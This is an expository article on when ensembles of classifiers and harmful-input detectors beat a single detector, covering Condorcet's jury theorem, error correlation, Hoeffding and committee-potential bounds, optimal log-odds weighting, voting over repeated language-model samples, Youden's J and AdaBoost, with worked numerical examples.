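# When an ensemble of classifiers beats a single detector: independence, better-than-random members, bounds and tests

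## Classifiers, detectors and what counts as an improvement

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and returns one label from a fixed list. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called its members, together with a rule that combines their answers into one. The most common rule is the majority vote, which returns the label that more than half of the members choose. Engineers build ensembles hoping that several imperfect classifiers together will make fewer mistakes than one alone. Whether they do depends on how often the members err and how often they err on the same inputs. The answer can also depend on which single classifier the ensemble is compared with.

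The mathematics began with juries in 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published his *Essai* on majority decisions. Swetz and Barnett (2020), in *Mathematical Treasures*, describe its aim as giving people enough assurance that the decisions of juries and electorates are correct. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if the voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong. The theorem was largely forgotten after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, and the name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to go back to a 1975 article by Grofman. Machine learning researchers took up the idea around 1990, when Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, used cross-validation to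 tune neural networks, then combined similar networks to reduce the remaining error. Dietterich (2000), in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, surveyed a range of methods for building ensembles.

### Detectors and their two kinds of mistake

A detector is a classifier with two labels, harmful and harmless. It computes a score for each input and flags the input as harmful when the score passes a threshold. One example is a filter that checks every request before it reaches a chatbot.

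The error rate of any classifier is the share of inputs that it labels wrongly. For a detector this single number mixes two mistakes with very different costs. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. (Courts have the same problem: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives false convictions and false acquittals as examples of type-1 and type-2 errors.) If a share π of all inputs is harmful, then

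$$\text{error rate} = \pi\,(1-\text{detection rate}) + (1-\pi)\,(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

When harmful inputs are rare, the error rate can rank a useless detector above a useful one. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A detector that never flags anything errs on those 10, an error rate of 1%. A second detector catches nine of the 10 but wrongly flags 20 harmless requests, so it errs on 21, or 2.1%. Lowering a detector's threshold can only add flags, both correct and false, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed and compares detection rates. Most of the classical theory of ensembles is nevertheless about the error rate.

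### Two detectors on ten inputs

Here are two made-up detectors, A and B, and ten inputs, half of them harmful.

| Input | Truth | A | B | Who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | flag | flag | neither |
| 2 | harmful | flag | flag | neither |
| 3 | harmful | flag | flag | neither |
| 4 | harmful | flag | pass | B |
| 5 | harmful | pass | pass | both |
| 6 | harmless | pass | pass | neither |
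| 7 | harmless | pass | pass | neither |
| 8 | harmless | pass | pass | neither |
| 9 | harmless | flag | pass | A |
| 10 | harmless | flag | flag | both |

Each detector errs on three of the ten inputs, so both have an error rate of 30%. But A has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, while B has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

The joint error rate is the share of inputs on which both members are wrong. Here both are wrong on inputs 5 and 10, so it is 20%. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, call it "double fault", and *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) calls it "tandem loss". The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines the sample version as an average over n labelled inputs, with each input scored 1 if both members get it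 wrong and 0 otherwise.

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two members give different outputs. A and B differ on inputs 4 and 9, so their disagreement rate is again 20%. With more than two classes, two members can disagree and both be wrong. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, count every difference in output, whereas Kuncheva and Whitaker count only the inputs on which exactly one member is right. The two counts are the same for detectors, because detectors have only two labels.

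The error correlation φ measures how far the members' mistakes fall together. If A and B erred independently, each at 30%, they would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of inputs. They are both wrong on 20%. To turn this excess into a correlation, sort the inputs into four counts: *a* where both are right (6), *b* where only A is right (1), *c* where only B is right (1) and *d* where both are wrong (2). Then

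$$\varphi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{6\cdot 2-1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{7\cdot 3\cdot 7\cdot 3}} = \frac{11}{21}\approx 0.52.$$

Kuncheva and Whitaker give this formula, using the symbol ρ. Independent errors give a φ of 0, and φ reaches 1 only when the two members err on exactly the same inputs. Ten inputs are far too few to estimate φ reliably. If B had correctly passed input 10, that one changed answer would have lowered φ from 0.52 to 0.22.

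In the average of two classifiers' error rates, a mistake that both make counts in full and a mistake that only one makes counts by half. So, for two classes, the joint error rate equals the average error rate minus half the disagreement rate. If the average error rate is 30% and the disagreement rate is 20%, the joint error rate is 30% − 10% = 20%. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* points out that, with two classes, disagreement does not depend on the true labels, so one can estimate it from unlabelled data. This is useful for a detector in service, whose traffic arrives without labels, although estimating the average error rate still requires labelled inputs.

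A high disagreement rate does not by itself show that an ensemble is good. The detectors in the table disagree on a fifth of the inputs, yet combining them gains nothing. Every input that B flags, A flags too, so both columns could have come from the same score, with a stricter threshold for B. With two members, the majority vote ties whenever they differ, and some rule must break the tie. The pair behaves exactly like A if the rule flags an input when either member does, and exactly like B if it requires both.

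Kuncheva and Whitaker give a related example with three classifiers. Two are always right and the third is always wrong, so the majority is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the majority always wrong. The entropy of the votes, one of the ten diversity measures in their study, is at its maximum in both cases. The disagreement rate, averaged over the three pairs, also stays at two thirds. The average joint error rate rises from zero to one third, because unlike disagreement and φ, it doesn't treat right and wrong symmetrically.

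### Better than which single detector?

"The ensemble beats a single detector" can mean at least three things, and authors do not always say which.

The weakest claim is that the ensemble's error rate is lower than the mean of its members' error rates. That mean is also the error rate expected from picking a member at random for each input. Theisen and colleagues use it as the baseline for their "ensemble improvement rate", which is the mean minus the majority vote's error rate, divided by the mean. They divide because the plain difference tends to be small when the task is easy, which makes tasks of different difficulty hard to compare.

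A more demanding claim is that the ensemble beats its best member. Take three detectors with error rates of 5%, 25% and 30%, and suppose, generously, that their errors are independent. The majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

- the two weak members are both wrong on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of inputs, and outvote or join the strong one;
- the strong member is wrong together with exactly one weak member on 0.05 × (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 2% of inputs.

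The ensemble's error rate adds up to 9.5%, which is less than half the members' average of 20% but nearly twice the best member's 5%. Adding the other two detectors to the best one and counting votes equally would therefore produce more errors than using the best one alone.

All three members in this example are better than a coin toss and make independent errors, yet the ensemble does not beat the best of them. This conflicts with an often-repeated claim by Dietterich, who cites Hansen and Salamon. He says that a necessary and sufficient condition for an ensemble to beat any of its individual members is that the members are accurate (better than random guessing) and diverse (making different errors). His supporting calculation gives all members the same error rate, so it does not cover cases where the best member is more accurate than the average one.

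The choice between the average member and the best member as the baseline matters less when the members are alike. Networks that share an architecture and a training set, and differ only in their random starting weights, tend to have similar error rates, so the average is a reasonable stand-in for the best. With unlike detectors, such as a keyword list, a small text classifier and a large language model, the gap between average and best can be wide, and no sensible operator would have used the average member as the baseline.

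The third claim is that the ensemble beats one larger model that takes the same compute to run. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that for deep ensembles (neural networks trained independently from different random starts), training compute grows in proportion to the number of members, and each prediction takes several passes through a network. An ensemble that checks all traffic makes those passes on every request. A single larger detector could use the same compute, and an ensemble that beats all of its own members may still lose to it.

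The evidence on this comparison is mixed. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) compared ensembles with single models from the same family on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, using the same amount of computation for each. When that amount was large, ensembles were more accurate than big single networks such as EfficientNet-B7 or ResNet-200, but single models did better when it was small. The paper also reports that ensemble members can run in parallel on separate chips, and that training them all often takes much less computation than training an equally accurate single model.

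*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) fixed the number of parameters instead. It mainly studies random-feature models, which compute a set of randomly chosen features of the input and learn only how to weight them. It compares an ensemble of M models with D features each to a single model with all M × D features. The difference between them becomes negligible as the number of features per member grows. In experiments with neural networks, deep ensembles similarly did roughly as well as larger single models.

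These results do not directly contradict each other, because arithmetic operations and parameters are different resources, and a network can use few of one and many of the other. A comparison at equal resources therefore needs to specify which resource is equal. Accuracy on ImageNet is also very different from detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, so neither result can simply be assumed to hold for harmful-input detectors.

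### Where the inputs come from

Every rate defined so far is an average over some collection of inputs. Change the collection and the rates change too, φ included.

In the classical setting, the inputs are random draws from one fixed distribution, and the test sample comes from that same distribution. The joint error rate measured on a large enough labelled sample is then a good estimate of the rate on future inputs. Theisen and colleagues define their error rate and disagreement rate for this setting.

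The distribution of inputs often shifts after testing. A filter tested on English requests may start to receive requests in Swahili, or long documents instead of short questions. The formulas still hold on the new distribution, but the values measured on the old one no longer apply. Members can also start to fail together, because a gap in their shared training data affects all of them. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found little support for many engineers' hope that ensembles would be especially robust to such shifts. Ensembles did improve performance on shifted data, but by about as much as their accuracy on ordinary data would predict, and a larger single network could match the improvement. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles* reaches a similar conclusion with theoretical arguments that hold for any test distribution.

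In the third setting, an attacker chooses the inputs, so averages lose most of their meaning. Input 5 is the only one of the five harmful inputs that both A and B pass, but an attacker who discovers it will send only that input and get through every time.

Better detectors do not remove the problem. Suppose that two detectors each miss 1% of randomly generated harmful inputs, independently. Together they miss one in 10,000, so an attacker who generates and tests harmful variants at random needs about 10,000 attempts on average to find one that gets through, and a script can make those attempts. Few serious attackers would search at random. In a static attack, the attacker prepares inputs without regard to the defence under test; in an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises them against that defence, including all its members. Even if the detectors fail independently on random inputs, their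 joint failures may be easy to find deliberately.

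## Majority voting when errors are independent

The classical theory assumes that members err independently, meaning that knowing one member is wrong about an input does not change the chance that another is wrong about it too. Detectors trained on similar data seldom meet this assumption, and an attacker can make it fail. It is still the natural starting point, because it lets us calculate the exact error of a majority vote from the members' accuracies (one minus their error rates).

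### Condorcet's theorem

An ensemble with an odd number of members, N, cannot tie when it votes between two classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under Condorcet's theorem, if the members err independently and each is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right increases as N goes up through the odd numbers and converges to 1.

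The majority is right when at least m = (N+1)/2 members are right. The binomial formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways that can happen:

$$P_N=\sum_{k=m}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

If three members make independent errors and each is right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. That probability rises to 0.837 with five members and 0.922 with eleven.

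To see why extra members help, add two of them to a group of N and ask when the new pair changes the outcome. If the old majority won by three votes or more, two new votes cannot overturn it. The pair matters in only two cases:

- The old group was wrong by a single vote (m − 1 members right), and both newcomers are right. The pair corrects the decision.
- The old group was right by a single vote (m members right), and both newcomers are wrong. The pair spoils the decision.

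The number of ways to choose m − 1 members out of N equals the number of ways to choose m, so the two cases differ only in their powers of p and 1 − p. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

$$P_{N+2}-P_N=\binom{N}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly 2p − 1, which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. This proves the first conclusion. At p = 1/2, extra members don't change the group's accuracy, and below 1/2 each new pair lowers it. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a recursion of this kind. For p = 0.7, the first pair adds 0.084 to the accuracy, the second 0.053 and the third 0.037, so the returns diminish from the start.

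The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. As N grows, the share of members that are right approaches p. Since p is above 1/2, a majority is eventually right.

A majority is also more likely to be right when it wins by a wider margin. If the two classes are equally common and members are equally accurate on both, the odds that a majority with a d-vote margin is right are (p/(1−p))^d to 1. At p = 0.7, an 8–3 vote among eleven members is right 98.6% of the time, but a 6–5 vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single member. The ensemble's advantage over a single member therefore comes from inputs on which the vote is not close.

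### How fast the error falls

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the convergence as fast even for slightly competent voters, but the speed depends heavily on how far p is from 1/2. A majority vote of 13 members at 0.8 is right more than 99% of the time, as Grofman and colleagues point out, while a group at 0.51 needs about 4,100 members to reach 90%. For a fixed target accuracy, the number of members needed is roughly proportional to p(1−p)/(p−1/2)², so matching 11 members at 0.7 takes about 50 members at 0.6. This difference matters if every member has to run on every request.

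Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for sums of independent variables, gives a simple bound on the error. Let S be the number of members that are right. The vote fails when S is at most N/2. For any positive number s, the quantity exp(s(N/2 − S)) is at least 1 whenever the vote fails, and it is never negative, so its average is at least the probability of failure. Independence splits that average into N equal factors, one for each member. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8 − s(p−1/2)). Choosing s = 4(p−1/2) makes this as small as possible and gives

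$$\text{error}\le \exp\!\left(-2N\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

For p = 0.7 the bound is exp(−0.08N). Compare it with the exact error from the binomial formula:

| Members | Exact error | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 67.0% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 41.5% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 18.6% |
| 51 | 0.14% | 1.7% |

The bound is correct but very loose for small groups. It doesn't drop below the 30% error of a single member until the group has 17 members, although three members already do better than one. The bound is useful because it shows that the error shrinks exponentially, at nearly the right rate. Working out each factor exactly, without Hoeffding's simplification, gives the bound (4p(1−p))^(N/2), which is about exp(−0.087N) here.

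(Anyone looking up the formula should know that Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, print it once with a 4 in place of the 2. That must be a slip, because at 51 members it would put the error at 0.03%, below the exact value.)

### When members differ in accuracy

Real detectors are rarely equally good. Take three independent members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right in three situations:

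- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324;
- the strong member and exactly one weak member are right: 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432;
- only the two weak members are right: 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036.

The majority vote is correct with total probability 0.792. This is higher than the members' average accuracy of 0.7 but well below the best member's 0.9. The earlier trio, with error rates of 5%, 25% and 30%, also did better than its average member and worse than its best.

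The trouble is in the votes that the weak members win. They change the strong member's decision only when both of them disagree with it. In 3.6% of cases they correct a mistake, and in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of cases they overturn a right answer. In general, adding two members with accuracies p₂ and p₃ to one with accuracy p₁ helps exactly when

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\cdot\frac{p_3}{1-p_3}>\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

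Each fraction is the odds that a member is right, so the majority vote beats the best member only when the product of the other two members' odds exceeds the best member's odds. The weak members' odds are 1.5 each, and their product, 2.25, is far below the strong member's 9. Two equally good partners would each need odds above 3, an accuracy above 0.75, to improve on a member at 0.9. The earlier trio also fails this test, because the product of its two weaker members' odds is 7 and its best member's odds are 19.

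Adding more weak members does not fix this quickly. With four members at 0.6 beside the one at 0.9, the majority's accuracy falls further, to 0.786. Under equal voting, the group needs 32 members at 0.6 to be more accurate than the strong member alone.

So Condorcet's first conclusion can fail when members' accuracies differ. Majority accuracy can even fall steadily as the group grows, and can sink towards 1/2 if the newcomers' accuracies approach 1/2 fast enough (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The second conclusion holds more generally. Hoeffding's inequality does not require equal accuracies, so the bound still holds with the average accuracy in place of p, and the error goes to zero as the group grows if that average stays at least a fixed distance above 1/2. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) proves a version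 for any distribution of accuracies.

This result applies to very large groups. In a small group, the majority can do worse than a coin toss even when the members' average accuracy is above 1/2. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three members with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28, which average 0.52 but produce a majority that is right only 48% of the time.

### The best weights

Equal voting throws away what is known about the members. Nitzan and Paroush, two economists, took up the problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, report that Shapley proved the same result independently, and that they then found it already existed in pattern recognition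 and automata theory. Its answer is a weighted vote in which member i has the weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

the logarithm of its odds of being right.

Suppose that members err independently, that the two classes are equally common, and that each member has the same accuracy, p, on both. The best rule then weights each member's vote by the logarithm of its odds of being correct, p/(1 − p). To see why, consider how probable a given pattern of votes is on a harmful input, divided by how probable it is on a harmless one. A member that votes "harmful" multiplies this ratio by its odds, because it casts that vote with probability p on a harmful input and 1 − p on a harmless one. A member that votes "harmless" divides the ratio by its odds. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the members voting "harmful" have the larger total weight. The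 weighted vote therefore picks the more probable class for every pattern of votes, and no rule that uses only the votes can have a lower error.

When the errors are independent and the accuracies are known, the optimally weighted vote is the best rule for combining the members' votes, so it does at least as well as following the best member alone or taking a simple majority.

The optimal weighted vote sometimes only matches the best member. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights (in natural logarithms) are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weak members have a combined weight of 0.81, too little to outvote the strong one, so the optimal rule always follows the strong member and is right 90% of the time. The weighted vote is more accurate than the best member only if the other members' combined weight exceeds the best member's. With one member at 0.9 and the rest at 0.6, this requires at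 least six weaker members, and six improve accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Shapley and Grofman give an example in which weak members improve a weighted vote. Of five members, two have an accuracy of 0.9 and three have 0.6. The best member alone is right with probability 0.900, a simple majority with 0.877 and the weighted vote with 0.927. In the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and otherwise the majority of the three weak members decides. Several sets of weights produce this rule because they let the same combinations of members win.

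Small changes in accuracy can therefore switch the optimal rule abruptly. In a second example from Shapley and Grofman, the optimal rule for three members with accuracies 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 is to follow the most accurate one. If the first member's accuracy rises to 0.65, simple majority voting becomes optimal.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when the optimal rule is a simple majority, a single expert or something in between. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that, under certain assumptions about how expertise is distributed, the single expert is far more likely to be the optimal rule than the simple majority, especially on large panels. That comparison does not show how much choosing the wrong rule lowers accuracy. Grofman and colleagues, citing their own unfinished work, suggest that in large groups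 the optimal weights improve little on a simple majority.

The assumption that classes are equally common matters for detectors. Shapley and Grofman observe that when one class is rarer, the weights stay the same but the required majority changes. If 1% of inputs are harmful and three independent detectors are each right 90% of the time on both classes, a simple majority errs on 2.8% of inputs, which is worse than the 1% error rate of never flagging anything. The optimal rule adds the log-odds of the classes to the vote. In this example, it flags an input only when all three detectors do, and errs on about 0.37% of inputs.

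Berend and Kontorovich asked how low the error of the optimally weighted vote can go. They define a quantity that they call the committee potential,

$$\Phi=\sum_i\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and prove that the error is at most exp(−Φ/2). They also prove a lower bound, so the error goes to zero if and only if Φ grows without limit. Hoeffding's inequality is too crude for this job. If one member's accuracy approaches 1 while the others stay put, the true error goes to zero, but Hoeffding's bound tends to exp(−1/2), about 61%. The new bounds are still wide for small groups. For the trio at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, Φ is 0.96, which places the error somewhere between 0.2% and 62%, when the exact value is 10%.

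### Weights from test results

In practice nobody knows the members' true accuracies, so an engineer estimates each one from the share of labelled test inputs the member got right. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule based on such estimates is best for every possible set of true accuracies, so the ensemble is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as its best member.

Suppose members with true accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are each tested on ten inputs and, by luck, get 8, 7 and 7 right. The strong member's estimated odds of being correct are 4, and the weak pair's combined odds are (7/3)² ≈ 5.4. With weights based on these estimates, the weak pair overrules the strong member when they agree, and the ensemble's true accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.792. Picking the best member from the same test also depends on luck.

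A perfect score causes a different problem, because it produces infinite odds and an infinite weight. A member with a true accuracy of 0.6 gets five out of five about 8% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich analyse two ways to avoid this:

- Use the estimated accuracy minus 1/2 as the weight. This stays finite however short the test, but it cannot fully exploit one outstanding member. With the accuracies known exactly, they conjecture that this rule's error exceeds the optimal error by at most 1/16.
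- Start from a prior distribution over each accuracy. With a uniform prior, a member that got k of M test inputs right has the weight log((k+1)/(M−k+1)), so ten out of ten gives log 11 instead of infinity. This rule is optimal on average over the prior, but they could not find a useful bound on its error.

Their simulations used five members and averaged over 100,000 trials. In one experiment, they chose the accuracies that made the first alternative perform as badly as possible relative to the optimal rule. The plain log-odds weights did worse than both alternatives on very small tests, but better from about 13 test inputs per member. In the other experiment, they drew each accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule with the prior was best throughout, as expected when the prior is exactly right, and the plain log-odds weights needed about 60 inputs per member to overtake the first alternative.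 A simple majority was right only half the time in that experiment, but half of the members were worse than random, which favours any weighted rule. Equal votes should do better with deployed detectors, which are less likely to be worse than random.

The formal guarantees require far more data than the simulations did. For the trio at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, one reasonable setting of Berend and Kontorovich's theorem for estimated weights requires about 11,000 test inputs for the strongest member, and even then it guarantees only that the error is at most 92%. A second theorem uses only the observed scores and gives a rule for when to abstain. With 10,000 test inputs per member, this trio would almost certainly have to abstain every time. Both results are about large committees, and a team with three detectors will learn more by testing the finished ensemble on fresh labelled inputs.

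Grofman and colleagues propose estimating the accuracies without labels, by scoring how often each member agrees with the majority. More accurate members do agree more often when errors are independent, but in a group of three, each member's own vote is a large part of the majority. The member with accuracy 0.9 agrees with the majority 82% of the time and the members with accuracy 0.6 agree 76% of the time, a much smaller gap than the one between their accuracies. The weights they suggest, agreement minus 1/2, would be 0.32, 0.26 and 0.26. The two weaker members could then outvote the strong one, and the accuracy would be back at 0.792. The method suits larger groups better, but it still depends on independence, since members that copy one another also agree with the majority.

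## What better than random has to mean

Condorcet's theorem requires every member to be right more than half the time. This has only one meaning for a jury that hears one case, but a detector judges many inputs, some easy and some hard, and its accuracy is an average over all of them. Voting can make the results worse even when that average is well above 1/2.

### Accuracy on each input

Per-input accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble classifies a given input correctly. For repeated draws from one randomised classifier, such as a language model that can answer the same question differently each time, it is the probability that a single draw is correct.

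Suppose that per-input accuracy is 0.95 on 60% of inputs and 0.35 on the other 40%. The mean accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.71. As independent draws are added, a majority vote soon becomes almost always right on the easy inputs, but it becomes almost always wrong on the hard ones. Each draw on a hard input is more likely to be wrong than right, so by Condorcet's argument more draws make the majority more likely to be wrong. Overall accuracy falls from 71% with one draw to 65.9% with 11 and 60.6% with 51, and it tends to 60%.

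The theorem still holds on each input separately. Across inputs, however, the draws' errors are not independent, because the same inputs are hard for every draw. In this example the error correlation φ between two draws is 0.42, even though one draw does not affect the other on any given input.

A filter that asks a language model several times whether a request is harmful can therefore do worse than one that asks once. If the model recognises a particular harmful request 35% of the time, a majority vote of 51 draws catches it only 1.4% of the time.

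*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) proves the general result for repeated samples from one language model. It uses plurality voting, which returns the most frequent answer even if that answer gets less than half the votes. As the number of samples grows, accuracy converges to the share of inputs for which the model's most common answer is correct.

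The proof compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The expected score, δ, is the correct answer's probability minus the wrong answer's. If δ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the wrong answer ties or wins after N samples by exp(−Nδ²/2). If δ is negative for even one wrong answer, the correct answer eventually loses to it as N grows.

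Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reach the same limit and call it the modal ceiling. They estimate that the vote settles after a few dozen draws, but near-ties can take far longer. If the correct answer has probability 0.45 and the next most likely answer has probability 0.40, the Hoeffding bound guarantees 95% reliability only after about 2,400 draws.

For two classes, Fortuna and Bertalanič also limit how far voting can move accuracy in either direction. With mean accuracy p̄, the difference between the limit and p̄ is at most

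$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-\varphi).$$

In the 60/40 example, this allows a change of up to 24 percentage points, and the actual change is a loss of 11. The formula does not give the sign of the change, which depends on how per-input accuracy is spread around 1/2. The competence condition of Theisen and colleagues also restricts this spread.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the theory on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right on 54.4% of problems. Voting recovered almost none of that difference, as going from two samples to 30 raised plurality accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

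Across five benchmarks, their predictions differed from the observed accuracy by about half a point on average. This is a weaker test than it looks, because some of the predictions were for the same 30-sample teams they used to estimate the answer distributions. The prompts also told the models to answer before explaining. Two models reasoned first anyway and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting, while the others' accuracy changed by at most one point. So the small gains are probably specific to models that answer immediately, but the limit applies to both kinds.

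Making the samples more varied did not help either. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, increasing the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, lowered the correlation between samples and raised the chance that at least one was right. Plurality accuracy stayed the same because the extra variety went into wrong answers.

### More than two classes

Random guessing among K equally common classes is right 1/K of the time. A member can be right less than half the time and still be useful in a plurality vote. For example, if there are ten classes and each member gives the correct answer with probability 0.30 and each wrong answer with probability about 0.08, a large enough group of independent members will almost always return the correct answer.

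But a plurality vote can still be wrong when every member beats 1/K. Suppose there are three classes, and each member gives the correct answer with probability 0.40, one wrong answer with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.15. Each member beats the chance level of one third, but the vote converges to the wrong answer as members are added. On a given input, accuracy above 1/K is necessary for the correct answer to be the most common one, and accuracy above 1/2 is sufficient. Between those two levels, the outcome depends on whether the errors are spread across the wrong classes or concentrated on one.

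### Rare harmful inputs

With two classes, the chance level for accuracy is 1/2 only when harmful and harmless inputs are equally common. A detector that ignores its input and flags a random share q of everything has a detection rate of q and a false-alarm rate of q. If a share π of inputs is harmful, the detector's accuracy is πq + (1−π)(1−q). When π is below 1/2, accuracy is highest at q = 0, where the detector never flags anything. The chance level is then 1 − π, or 99% in the earlier example with 10 harmful requests in 1,000.

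The never-firing detector gets this score because its per-input accuracy is 1 on every harmless input and 0 on every harmful one. A vote among any number of such detectors gets the same score.

Majority voting can also make real detectors more like this useless one while lowering their error rate. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and each member independently has a 40% chance of flagging any harmful input and a 1% chance of flagging any harmless one. One member errs on 1.59% of inputs. A majority vote of eleven errs on only 0.75%, but its detection rate is 25%, and that rate approaches zero as more members are added.

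A better definition of chance uses the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is zero for every detector that ignores its input, whatever share it flags, and it does not depend on how common harmful inputs are. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between "judges", the classifiers that label language-model outputs in evaluations. One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 were violations. The last column, for a judge that never flags anything, is calculated from the same counts.

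| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Harmless responses flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Detection rate | 75.9% | 56.6% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

Accuracy puts the three in exactly the wrong order for anyone who wants to find violations, with the empty judge first.

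A positive J is also the right condition for applying the jury argument to detectors. As the group in the eleven-member example grows, the share of members that flag a harmful input approaches 40%, and the share that flag a harmless one approaches 1%. Any voting threshold between those shares will then separate the classes. The majority rule failed because its 50% threshold is above both. With eleven members, flagging an input when at least two members flag it would give a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. As before, this assumes that all harmful inputs are equally hard to detect, which is rarely true.

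J is less suited to choosing which detector to deploy, because it gives a point of detection rate the same weight as a point of false-alarm rate. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, two judges checked the format of 1,000 responses, 200 of which they should have flagged. One judge flagged 40 of the 200 and made no false alarms. The other flagged 50 but also wrongly flagged 20 of the remaining 800. J is higher for the second judge, at 0.225 against 0.20. Collot and colleagues wanted to compare how often different models show a given behaviour. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by the judge's J, so choosing the judge with the higher J makes sense for that purpose. An operator who has to deal with every false alarm could reasonably choose the first judge.

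### Boosting: beating chance on every reweighting

If the inputs are reweighted so that harmful and harmless ones count equally, J is twice the accuracy minus one. A detector with positive J therefore has accuracy above 1/2 on that reweighting. Boosting, the second classical route to a strong ensemble, requires much more. For every reweighting of the training inputs, it needs a classifier, possibly a different one each time, with accuracy above 1/2.

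*Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) formally defines a weak learner as a training procedure that accepts any set of weights on the training inputs, adding up to 1, and returns a classifier whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ. The margin over chance, γ, is a fixed positive number. The classifier can differ for each set of weights.

Kearns and Valiant asked whether anyone could turn such a procedure into an arbitrarily accurate classifier. Schapire found the first efficient method in 1989, and in 1995 he and Freund introduced AdaBoost, which is still the standard example. Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, reviews how it works. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and start with equal weights on all n training inputs. Each round t has four steps:

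1. Train a new member hₜ on the weighted inputs.
2. Compute its weighted error εₜ, the total weight of the inputs that it gets wrong.
3. Give it the voting weight αₜ = ½ ln((1−εₜ)/εₜ).
4. Multiply the weight of each input that it got wrong by exp(αₜ) and of each that it got right by exp(−αₜ), then divide all the weights by their sum, Zₜ, so that they again add up to 1.

After T rounds, the ensemble outputs the sign of f(x) = Σαₜhₜ(x), a weighted majority vote. Each weight αₜ is half the logarithm of the member's odds of being right, and the factor of ½ does not affect the outcome. The optimal rule for independent voters also uses log odds as weights, but AdaBoost computes the odds on the reweighted inputs.

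Detector A from the ten-input table illustrates one round. It errs on inputs 5, 9 and 10, so its error is 0.3 and its voting weight is 0.42. The update gives those three inputs a weight of 1/6 each and the other seven 1/14 each, so the inputs A got wrong now have half of the total weight. The latest member's errors have half of the weight after every round, so a copy of that member would have a weighted error of exactly 1/2 and could not meet the weak-learning condition.

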